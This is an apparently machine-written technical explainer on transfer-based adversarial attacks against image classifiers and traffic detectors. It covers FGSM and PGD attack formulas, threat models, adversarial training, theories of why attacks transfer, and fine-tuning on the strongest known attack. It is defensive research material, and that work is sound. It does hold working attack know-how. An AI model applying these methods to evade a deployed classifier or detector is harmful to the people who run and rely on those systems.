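# Defending deep networks against transfer-based black-box adversarial attacks

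## Transfer attacks and what a defender can change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are deep neural networks that label pictures. The changes are usually too small for a person to notice. The field's best-known illustration, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), is a photograph of a panda with a faint layer of noise over it. The photograph still looks like a panda, but the classifier labels it a gibbon.

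To build such an image, the attacker needs a model on which to find out which changes do damage. A company that runs its classifier behind a web interface can keep the model itself hidden. But adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that networks with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial examples. In a transfer attack, the attacker therefore builds the image on their own model and submits it to the hidden one. The attacker's model is the source model (papers also say surrogate or substitute), and the hidden model, which the defender wants to protect, is the target model.

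### Building an adversarial example

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct label. An attacker runs the same machinery in the other direction: the weights stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for every pixel value, and the sign of that entry shows whether raising or lowering the value increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value at once, by the same amount:

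$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $L$ the loss and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In this formula it limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the perturbation, which is simply the size of its largest entry. (Some attacks use other norms, such as $\ell_2$, the ordinary Euclidean length.)

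A common budget is 8/255. A digital image normally stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so the attacker may move each number up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker can make a change this small to every one of the 150,528 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results, to explain why these changes add up. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with $n$, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For the panda, a budget of about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record was enough.

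One step is crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method's inventors designed it for speed and not to find the best perturbation. The stronger version takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

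$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the budget allows. If a value has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues restarted this attack 100,000 times from random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjecture from this that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD.

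Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label and lowers the loss for it, so the plus sign becomes a minus.

### From source to target

Suppose the target is VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and the attacker has downloaded ResNet-50, a convolutional network of a different design. The attacker takes a photograph, runs ten steps of the iterated attack against ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, saves the result as an ordinary image file and uploads it. Saving the file affects the attack because image files store whole numbers, which rounds the perturbation. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) complain that several studies have measured success on unrounded images.

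Wang and colleagues ran this attack on 1,000 images from a set compatible with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It fooled the source ResNet 99.6% of the time, VGG-16 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different architecture, 7.5% of the time. The one-step attack fooled the ResNet much less often (49.2%) but VGG-16 more often (54.6%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra steps overfit by exploiting peculiarities of the ResNet that VGG-16 does not share.

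Much of the later work on attacks tries to undo that overfitting. The momentum variant carries over part of the earlier gradients at every step,

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \rVert_1},$$

and moves the image along the sign of $g_{t+1}$, where $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. This alone raised success on VGG-16 to 57.9% without any loss on the source. Other variants average the gradient over resized, shifted or warped copies of the image, attack several source models at once, disturb the source's internal features instead of its final output, or train a second network to produce the perturbations. The strongest attack in the benchmark, which combines transformations with random perturbations, reached 98.8% on VGG-16 and 90.6% on the vision transformer, still from a single ResNet-50. These figures belong to a generous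 budget, twice the 8/255 above. Even so, a defender who has stopped plain PGD from one source model has stopped a weak attack.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and runs PGD on it directly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this as a very strong assumption whose main use is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and has two broad options. They can transfer an attack from another model, or they can query the target by repeatedly submitting an image, reading the reply and adjusting the image. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from small differences between replies. If it returns only a label, the attacker has to search along the boundary between two labels. NIST reports that recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000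 queries.

A pure transfer attack needs no queries before the final submission, so rate limits, fees and monitoring for suspicious series of inputs do little against it. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a malware author who wants to get past a victim's scanner but cannot test the malware against it first. The survey of 164 attacks also includes hybrids, in which the attacker uses a source model to find a good starting point for queries, or uses the target's replies to make the source model more like the target.

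NIST sorts attackers into white-box (full knowledge), black-box (limited knowledge) and a wide grey zone between them (partial knowledge). But an attacker can know everything about one part of a system and nothing about another, which a single scale doesn't show. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) splits the attacker's knowledge into four kinds, each with its own levels, roughly as follows.

| What may stay hidden | Full knowledge | Partial knowledge | Limited knowledge |
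|---|---|---|---|
| The model | the weights | the exact architecture | a list of possible architectures |
| The data | the training set | other samples from the same distribution | data from elsewhere |
| The training procedure | the whole procedure | one feature of it, such as the loss function | nothing |
| The defence | the method and its settings | the method only | a list of candidates, or no idea that a defence exists |

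Transfer attacks can do much more damage when the attacker knows about the defence. Mądry and colleagues tested a hardened network that correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, a 20-step white-box PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 45.8%. They also ran seven-step transfer attacks from two source models that shared the network's architecture and training data. Accuracy fell to 64.2% when the source had been hardened in the same way, but only to 86.0% when the source had ordinary training. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's scheme, these two transfer attackers differ only in whether they know about the defence, and the difference in accuracy was about 22 percentage points. This result comes from one network and one dataset, but it suggests that testing a defence only with ordinary source models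 can miss what an informed attacker could do. Published defences have often failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

### Adversarial training and its price

Mądry and colleagues hardened their network by adversarial training, the standard defence, in which the defender trains the model on adversarial examples generated afresh as it learns. They write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

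$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss for each image $x$ with label $y$ drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Training is the outer minimum, where the defender chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, the defender runs PGD against the current weights for each batch of images, takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images, and repeats the process with the new weights.

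The defence depends on how well the defender solves the inner problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on one-step attacks on handwritten digits and cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Oddly, examples built on the undefended model and transferred to the hardened one caused slightly more errors (19.6%) than a direct attack on it. The survey *Adversarial Examples* reports a later finding of the same kind and attributes it to gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points towards the model's mistakes, but the mistakes remain and an attacker can find them with another model. Mądry and colleagues found that at large perturbation budgets a network trained on one-step examples had no resistance to PGD.

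Solving the inner problem properly takes a lot of computation. With the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used, each weight update requires seven extra gradient computations. Small networks trained this way ended up predicting the same class for every image. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unattacked inputs, so a business using it would lose accuracy even if no one ever attacked. Mądry and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) compared undefended models with the best adversarially trained ones of the same architecture and found that clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 63.0% on ImageNet.

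Researchers disagree about whether robustness has to reduce clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a trade-off exists in a simple setting. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in linear regression, training on perturbed data can raise the clean error even when some predictor has no error on clean or perturbed inputs. It also proves that robust self-training avoids the loss in that case, and on CIFAR-10 this method reduced both kinds of error. So part of the accuracy loss seems to come from the training method. But the 17-point gap on ImageNet dates from three years after that paper, and it explains the appeal of defences that sacrifice less accuracy. The formula above guards against an attacker who has the model's weights. A defender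 who only has to stop transfer attacks faces a weaker attacker and may not need to give up as much accuracy.

### What the defender can change

The defender can change the training examples. Most powerful attack (MPA) fine-tuning starts with a trained model, searches for the attack that hurts it most, and continues training on stored samples of that attack. Reusing stored samples takes far less computation than generating new ones at every step, but the model may learn to resist little beyond those samples. A related approach trains on attacks built with other people's public models.

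The defender can also change the model's architecture, training data or both, so that it differs from any model the attacker is likely to have. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the gap between 36.5% and 7.5% suggests how much a change of architecture might help, and the strongest attack's 90.6% suggests how much of that benefit an attacker can undo.

Finally, the defender can change what the attacker sees. Defenders ordinarily keep the weights secret and return only a label, without confidence scores, but Sitawarin and colleagues judge these measures inadequate on their own because transfer attacks bypass them. A less obvious option is to let the attacker work on a decoy version of the model. The luring effect occurs when the decoy leads the attacker to perturbations that do not fool the protected model, or that fool the two models differently.

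### Measuring success

Researchers report the outcome as accuracy under attack, the share of attacked inputs that the target still classifies correctly, or as attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target gets wrong. The two add up to 100% when they cover the same images and any wrong label counts as a success, but they often cover different images.

An attack's success rate depends on which images are counted. Suppose a target model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. The attacker then perturbs all 1,000, and the target misclassifies 300 more images while still getting the original 100 wrong, so its accuracy under attack is 60%. Wang and colleagues define the success rate over all images, which gives 40%. Suya and colleagues note that the evaluations they surveyed consider only images classified correctly before the attack, which gives 300 out of 900,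 or 33%. If only 500 of the perturbed images fooled the source model, and the target misclassifies 300 of those, a researcher who transfers only those 500 will report a success rate of 60%, even though accuracy under attack is also 60%. For targeted attacks, the success rate and accuracy are even less closely related, because a wrong label other than the chosen one lowers accuracy without counting as a success.

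Counting errors that the target would have made anyway inflates attack success rates, especially for hardened models, which make more of these errors. A model with 63% clean accuracy misclassifies 37% of untouched images, and a success rate computed over all images counts every one as a successful attack. Something like this probably explains a puzzling result in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where momentum raised the success rate by 21 points on VGG-16 but only from 39.7% to 40.6% on an adversarially trained target. Most of that 40% may be images the target would have misclassified without an attack.

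Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose correcting an attack's success rate for the model's errors on clean images. Their score is the square of the success rate minus the square of the clean error rate, and it runs from −1 to 1. One transfer attack in their survey fooled Inception-v3, a convolutional network, 45.4% of the time. The clean error rate for that architecture, which they had to take from a different paper, was 23.8%, so the corrected score is 0.149.

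A defence's reported accuracy also depends on which attacks are counted. Sitawarin and colleagues test each defence with 24 source models and 11 attack algorithms and report its accuracy under the most damaging pair of model and algorithm, assuming that the attacker knows the defence and chooses well. Averaging over all the pairs would give a higher accuracy, but it would describe an attacker who chooses a pair at random.

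## Theory of why attacks transfer

The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues explains why many tiny changes to an image can add up to a wrong label. The same arithmetic, applied to two models instead of one, gives the simplest account of transfer. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive it as follows. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the image, and $\hat g$ the gradient of the source's loss. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the target's loss rises by about

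$$\ell(x+\delta, y) - \ell(x, y) \;\approx\; \delta \cdot g .$$

The attacker can't see $g$, so they choose the $\delta$ that makes $\delta \cdot \hat g$ as large as possible. If the budget limits the $\ell_2$ norm to $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move a distance $\varepsilon$ straight along $\hat g$. Putting that perturbation into the formula gives

$$\text{rise in the target's loss} \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, \lVert g \rVert_2 \cos\theta ,$$

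where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has $\cos\theta = 1$. So the size of the target's gradient limits what anyone can do with this budget, and the alignment of the gradients determines how much of that a transfer attacker gets. The size of the source's gradient cancels out, and only its direction matters.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker's best choice is the fast gradient sign method step computed on the source model. This step raises the target model's loss by about $\varepsilon \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\hat g_i)\, g_i$, where $\hat g$ and $g$ are the gradients of the source's and target's losses with respect to the input.

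### A linear example

In a simple example, each classifier multiplies two features by its weights, adds the results to get a score, and is correct whenever the score is positive. The source model has weights (1, 1), so an attacker who subtracts $\varepsilon$ from both features lowers its score by $2\varepsilon$. The same perturbation affects three possible targets very differently.

| Target's weights | Score lost to the transfer attack | Score lost to a direct attack |
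|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | $3\varepsilon$ | $3\varepsilon$ |
| (2, −1) | $\varepsilon$ | $3\varepsilon$ |
| (1, −1) | 0 | $2\varepsilon$ |

The score of the target with weights (2, 1) falls even more than the source's. Its weights differ from the source's in size but have the same signs, which is all the attacker needs under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. For the target with weights (2, −1), the change to the second feature undoes half of the damage from the first. Whether the label changes also depends on the starting score. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this target misclassifies an image that started at 0.05 but still correctly classifies one that started at 0.2.

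Real images have far more features, so weak alignment can be enough for an attack to transfer. Suppose a linear target has weights of equal size $m$ for all 150,528 values of an image, and 55% of those weights have the same sign as the source's. The cosine is only 0.1, but the transfer attack still changes the target's output by about $15{,}000\,\varepsilon m$, a tenth of the change from a direct attack.

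The target with weights (1, −1) is as easy to attack directly as the source, but this transfer attack has no effect on it. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) also give examples of failed transfer in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, and conclude that a defender may be able to stop transfer attacks even on a model that is vulnerable to direct ones. But from their measurements, they estimate that adversarial examples fill a space of about 25 dimensions and that two different models share a significant fraction of it, so a defender who blocks one shared direction may leave many others open.

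### Three measurements

Demontis and colleagues turn the derivation into quantities that a researcher can compute without running an attack:

- $S$, the size of the target's gradient.
- $R$, the cosine between the source's and the target's gradients.
- $V$, the variance of the source's loss at a given image when the attacker retrains the source on fresh samples from the same distribution.

$V$ is included because many-step attacks overfit to their source model, which the formula does not account for. If the peaks of the source model's loss move with every new training set, the peak that the attacker reaches is probably specific to that model.

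They tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s, training source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeating the experiment ten times. The models were support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). They trained a strongly and a weakly regularized version of each; regularization limits a model's complexity, for instance by penalizing large weights. Among the models they could attack by gradient, the strongly regularized version always had smaller gradients and resisted direct attacks better. Strongly regularized sources also produced attacks that transferred better, even when the attacker had only a fifth of the source's training data. The cosine $R$ correlated with the damage a transfer attack did relative to a direct one. Experiments on Android malware confirmed the main findings.

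These are small models, and $S$ and $V$ can be compared only between models that use the same learning algorithm. The weakly regularized logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. The derivation doesn't cover random forests, which have no gradient to align with, but attacks from most other models still fooled them on the digits. One tree distinguished 8s from 9s by checking whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

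### Robust and non-robust features

A cosine measures alignment but does not explain its cause. In the linear example, if both features tend to be higher for the correct class, training will normally give both a positive weight. A target with weights (1, −1) would be immune to the attack but less accurate on clean inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) builds a general explanation on this idea.

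They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one, and they write the two possible labels as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each image:

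$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

Suppose a feature averages 0.5 in the direction of the correct label. If the attacker's budget allows a shift of 0.3, the feature still averages 0.2 and is robust. If the budget allows a shift of 0.8, the average falls to −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong label. A useful feature that fails the second condition for every $\gamma \ge 0$ is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training encourages a network to use any useful feature, robust or not.

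To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog until a standard classifier labelled it a cat, then stored it under the label "cat". They trained a new network only on such pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

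A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that a little ordinary, visible evidence had leaked into the new labels. A second version of the experiment is less open to this objection. It gave every class one fixed wrong label, so all dogs were labelled as cats. A network that learned from the visible shape would call real dogs cats and fail the test. The trained network still scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried information about cats.

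Non-robust features would explain why attacks transfer. They are properties of the data, so two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same ones, and each shared feature shifts both networks' gradients in the same direction. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the mislabelled set, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from the set were also the ones that the ResNet's adversarial examples fooled most often. This correlation is consistent with the explanation but offers only weak support, since it rests on five points.

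Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that exploit no such feature, and they don't transfer, as the theory predicts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a more serious objection. It compares four ways of training and finds that non-robust features taken from networks trained with labels are largely useless to networks trained by self-supervision, which learn from images without labels. This suggests that the features are shortcuts specific to one style of training, which would weaken the claim that they belong to the data alone. The objection doesn't affect the explanation of transfer in the usual case, where attacker and defender both train with labels.

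Accuracy can also explain transfer without reference to features. For problems with two labels, *TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) proves that an attack that fools one accurate classifier will usually fool another if the attacked inputs are distributed much like ordinary ones. If two models each err on at most 5% of ordinary images, an attack fools one of them 95% of the time, and the attacked images differ in distribution from ordinary ones by at most 0.1, then the attack fools the other at least 75% of the time. Small perturbations often fail the last condition. If a filter could catch 90% of attacked images while flagging 1% of ordinary ones, the difference would be at least 0.89, and the theorem would not guarantee any transfer.

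### Why different gradients are not enough

A defender might hope to train a target whose gradients are perpendicular to those of every likely source. The main result of Yang and colleagues shows what else this requires. They count an attack as transferring if both models label the original image correctly and both get the attacked one wrong. For untargeted attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$, they prove

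$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\dfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. $F$ is the source and $G$ the target, and $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are their average losses on clean images. $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to a wrong label on any image, and $B$ is the largest gradient either model has. $\overline{S}$ is the highest cosine between their gradients anywhere. The number $\beta$ measures smoothness: moving the image by a distance $d$ changes a model's gradient by at most $\beta d$, so a small $\beta$ means a smooth model.

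The square root is the cosine of half the angle $\theta$ between the two gradients. A single perturbation cannot point along two different gradients, and the best compromise lies halfway between them, at an angle of $\theta/2$ from each.

Perpendicular gradients alone lower the bound on transfer only slightly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each model has an average loss of 0.1, with $\ell_{\min} = 5$, $\varepsilon B = 1$ and $\beta\varepsilon^2 = 0.5$. The bound is 8.0% with identical gradients ($\overline{S} = 1$) and 7.2% with perpendicular ones ($\overline{S} = 0$). If the gradients stay perpendicular but the models are six times less smooth, so that $\beta\varepsilon^2 = 3$, the bound rises to 68%.

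A gradient describes a model only near the point where it is measured, so an attack can transfer between two models even if their gradients differ. Imagine two decision boundaries (the lines at which each model switches labels) shaped like staircases along the same diagonal, one going right and then up, the other up and then right. They are perpendicular to each other almost everywhere along the way but never more than a step apart, so a perturbation that carries an image well past one also carries it past the other. However, smooth models can't have boundaries with such sharp corners.

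Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on transfer, which rises as the models' gradients align and tightens as the models become smoother. So smoothing two models that still have similar gradients strengthens the guarantee that attacks will transfer between them.

In experiments, too, different gradients were not enough. Yang and colleagues trained an ensemble (several models that vote) for dissimilar gradients alone, and PGD with a budget of 0.1 reduced its accuracy on handwritten digits to 0.0%. With smoothness added, accuracy was 93.0%. This gap doesn't measure transfer alone, because the attack was white-box on the whole ensemble and smoothness also makes each member harder to fool. GAL, an earlier defence that also penalizes similar gradients without enforcing smoothness, provides more direct evidence, since attacks still transferred between its members at a high rate.

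The bound is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee for real networks. $\ell_{\min}$ is a minimum over all images, so a single photograph that one model confidently mislabels brings it close to zero and makes the denominator negative. Researchers instead use the formula to see how transfer depends on the properties of the two models. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), for example, splits it into separate smoothness and gradient terms for each model. This is useful to a defender, who controls the target's terms but not the source's.

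### From one image to another

The cosine, the gradient's size and the starting score all depend on the image, so an average transfer rate can hide large differences between images. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured these differences. They trained one source and 100 targets that differed only in their random initial weights, then made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 handwritten digits.

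On average, an adversarial example fooled 8% of the targets. Examples made from the same digit fooled similar shares of the targets, with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all examples. A few digits produced examples that fooled most targets, but the majority produced examples that fooled very few. A smaller run on CIFAR-10 gave a higher average, 36%, and the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.19 for examples made from the same image and 0.45 across all examples.

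Katzir and Elovici then added a second CIFAR-10 source model, again identical apart from its starting weights, and attacked the same images in the same way. Leaving out the attacks that fooled no target from either source, the outcomes from the two sources matched in only 27% of cases. They conclude that an attacker can't tell in advance whether an attack on a particular image will transfer, and that anyone who needs an attack to succeed, such as someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition, should not rely on transfer.

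The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Their attack produces images that lie only just across the source's decision boundary, where a slight difference between two models decides whether the attack transfers. Demontis and colleagues avoid such minimal perturbations and use the whole perturbation budget, because attacks that the source misclassifies with high confidence transfer better. The argument also doesn't help against an attacker who loses little by failing, or one who can choose to attack one of the few images that fool nearly every model.

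### What follows for each defence

Retraining on a stored attack should shrink the target network's gradient in the directions the attack used, which means the network relies less on the features the attack manipulated. This should also help against other attacks on the same features, but it may help little against attacks on different ones.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) find in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that attacks transfer weakly between an ordinary and an adversarially trained model, even if they share an architecture, but more strongly between two adversarially trained models with different architectures. Adversarial training seems to make a model less like ordinary models and more like other adversarially trained ones. This would explain why the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost far more accuracy to attacks crafted on an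 adversarially trained model than to those crafted on an ordinary one.

A new architecture should help only so far as it changes what the network computes from pixels. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two networks that have different internals but give the same output for every input. An attack on the pixels transfers perfectly between them, but an attack on the numbers inside a layer usually doesn't. If one network's internal representation is a random rotation of the other's and has 512 dimensions, an attack on the first network's layer changes the second network's output on average only about 3.5% as much as the first's. Someone who uploads an image can change only its pixels, so rearranging the internals is no defence in itself. A new architecture trained on the old data will probably also learn many of the same non-robust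 features.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 deepfake detectors with different combinations of architecture, pretraining and training data to separate the effect of each on transfer. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, sharing the exact architecture raised transfer success by 22 percentage points, more than any other shared property. Under an attack that also had to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, shared pretraining and shared training data raised it most, by 21 and 19 points. The protection a defender gains by changing only the architecture therefore depends on the attack used.

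A decoy defence aims for the pair (1, 1) and (1, −1), where an attacker who follows the decoy's gradient makes no progress on the protected model. The luring effect's loss function trains for this kind of separation. But both models have to be accurate on the same images, which pushes them towards the same useful features. The separation also has to hold across the whole perturbation budget, where smoothness matters. A decoy also doesn't protect against an attacker who uses a different source.

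### The attacker's choice of source

The gradient account describes only a small neighbourhood of one image, and an attack that takes many steps with a large budget may leave it. Like the TRS bound, the account also takes the source as given, while an attacker can collect several sources and use whichever works. In the linear example, the target with weights (1, −1) is safe from a source with weights (1, 1). But an attacker who also has a source with weights (2, −1) can subtract $\varepsilon$ from the first feature and add it to the second, which lowers the target's output by $2\varepsilon$, as much as a direct attack would.

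Against the deepfake detectors, transfer attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with the other method, averaged over sources. Mamede and colleagues then counted an image as a success if any source and either attack fooled the target, excluding sources that shared the target's architecture or had been trained on all the fake images used to train the target. By this measure, the success rate was 64.5%. That figure assumes the attacker always finds the right source for the image. An attacker with one submission and no feedback from the target can't do this reliably and would do worse. But the exclusions left only 60 or 80 perturbed versions of each image, depending on the target, and an attacker who can submit them all doesn't need to know which one will work.

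## Fine-tuning on the most powerful attack

A defender cannot train a model on every attack it might face. Most powerful attack (MPA) fine-tuning therefore uses the strongest known attack, on the assumption that a model that withstands it should also withstand milder ones. The idea comes from image forensics, where an "attack" can be as simple as rotating a picture.

### Catching edited photographs

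Cameras usually save photographs as JPEG files, which compresses them. Editing such a photograph and saving it again compresses it a second time, which leaves statistical traces. Detecting double compression is therefore an indirect way to detect tampering, and a forger will try to hide the traces.

In *Higher-Order, Adversary-Aware, Double JPEG-Detection via Selected Training on Attacked Samples*, Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2017) trained a support vector machine (SVM) on 960 measurements of each image. An SVM places the boundary between two classes as far as it can from the nearest examples of either. They then tested the SVM on 17 manipulations and measured the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the SVM gives a random manipulated image a higher score than a random image compressed only once, and it is 0.5 for guessing.

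The detector recognised plain double compression perfectly but performed much worse under most of the manipulations. The two worst were ordinary resizing and a filter designed to erase compression traces. Barni and colleagues added 4,800 samples of each to the training data and retrained the SVM. In a third round they added 4,800 samples of another kind of resizing. The table gives the AUC after each round for some of the manipulations.

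| Manipulation | Original detector | Trained on two attacks | Trained on three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-erasing filter (added in round two) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Resizing, bicubic (added in round two) | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Resizing, nearest-neighbour (added in round three) | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Rotation, nearest-neighbour | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Rotation, bicubic | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
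| Median filtering | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Contrast enhancement | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Much of the improvement carried over to manipulations the detector had not seen in training, such as median filtering. It carried over less well to nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies the closest original pixel, whereas bicubic resizing blends several. Barni and colleagues closed that gap only after finding it in their own tests, and a defender in practice would have to find such gaps first. Contrast enhancement, which the original detector had handled almost perfectly, became slightly harder to detect. Performance also remained below average in some cases. For images compressed first at quality 80 and then at 85, the AUC on nearest-neighbour resizing was only 0.78 even after the third round.

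These results already cast some doubt on whether any single attack is the "most powerful". Barni and colleagues trained on two attacks from the start because the attacks alter an image in completely different ways, and learning to recognise one does not help with the other. An attack's power also depends on the detector. For detectors that look only at how often each value occurs in an image, theory gives the best possible attack within a given distortion limit. That attack had almost no effect on the 960-measurement detector (AUC 0.98), which also compares neighbouring pixels.

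### The procedure

For a neural network, the method goes as follows:

1. Train the model on ordinary data.
2. Run every available attack on the finished model and record the damage.
3. Pick the attack that does the most damage, or several if they work in unrelated ways.
4. Store the attacked samples with their correct labels and add them to the training data.
5. Continue training the model on the enlarged set.
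6. Test it on samples of the other attacks. If one still works, add its samples too and repeat.

Barni and colleagues explain the effect with a drawing. Ordinary training data leave a wide empty space around the legitimate samples, and the detector classifies much of that space as legitimate because it saw no training samples there. Attacked samples fall in this space, so training on them with the label "manipulated" forces the boundary closer to the legitimate samples.

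Suppose a detector of malicious network traffic uses a single feature. Legitimate records lie between 0 and 1, malicious ones lie between 9 and 10, and the boundary is at 5, halfway between 1 and 9. An attacker who can lower the feature by up to 5 moves a malicious record from 9 to 4, and it passes as legitimate. The defender adds malicious samples at 4 to the training data, which moves the boundary to 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4. The detector now catches both this attack and a weaker one that stops at 4.8. To evade it, the attacker would have to lower the feature by more than 6.5, which exceeds the limit of 5.

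The weaker attack fails because it moves the record in the same direction as the stronger one, but not as far. If the attacker changes a second feature instead, the record may cross the boundary in a place that the new samples did not affect. The defence also causes a false alarm on an unusual but legitimate record at 3, which used to pass.

### The first test on network traffic

In *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks*, Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues (2021) applied the method to convolutional networks and gradient-based attacks. They also applied a second defence, which changes the target's architecture. One of their datasets contains traffic from nine internet-connected devices, partly generated by the botnets Mirai and BASHLITE. Another contains domain names, some belonging to real websites and some generated by malware. They used two networks,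 with nine and fifteen convolutional layers, and alternated which was the source and which was the target.

Most attacks did not transfer. Nowroozi and colleagues list five that did, all between networks trained on the same data, and they fine-tuned only the targets that these attacks had fooled. The five used three types of attack: I-FGSM, which repeats the fast gradient sign step; JSMA, which alters the most influential input values one at a time; and L-BFGS, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. The published results cover four of the five cases and omit the JSMA samples generated on the nine-layer network, which had fooled the fifteen-layer network on device traffic every time.

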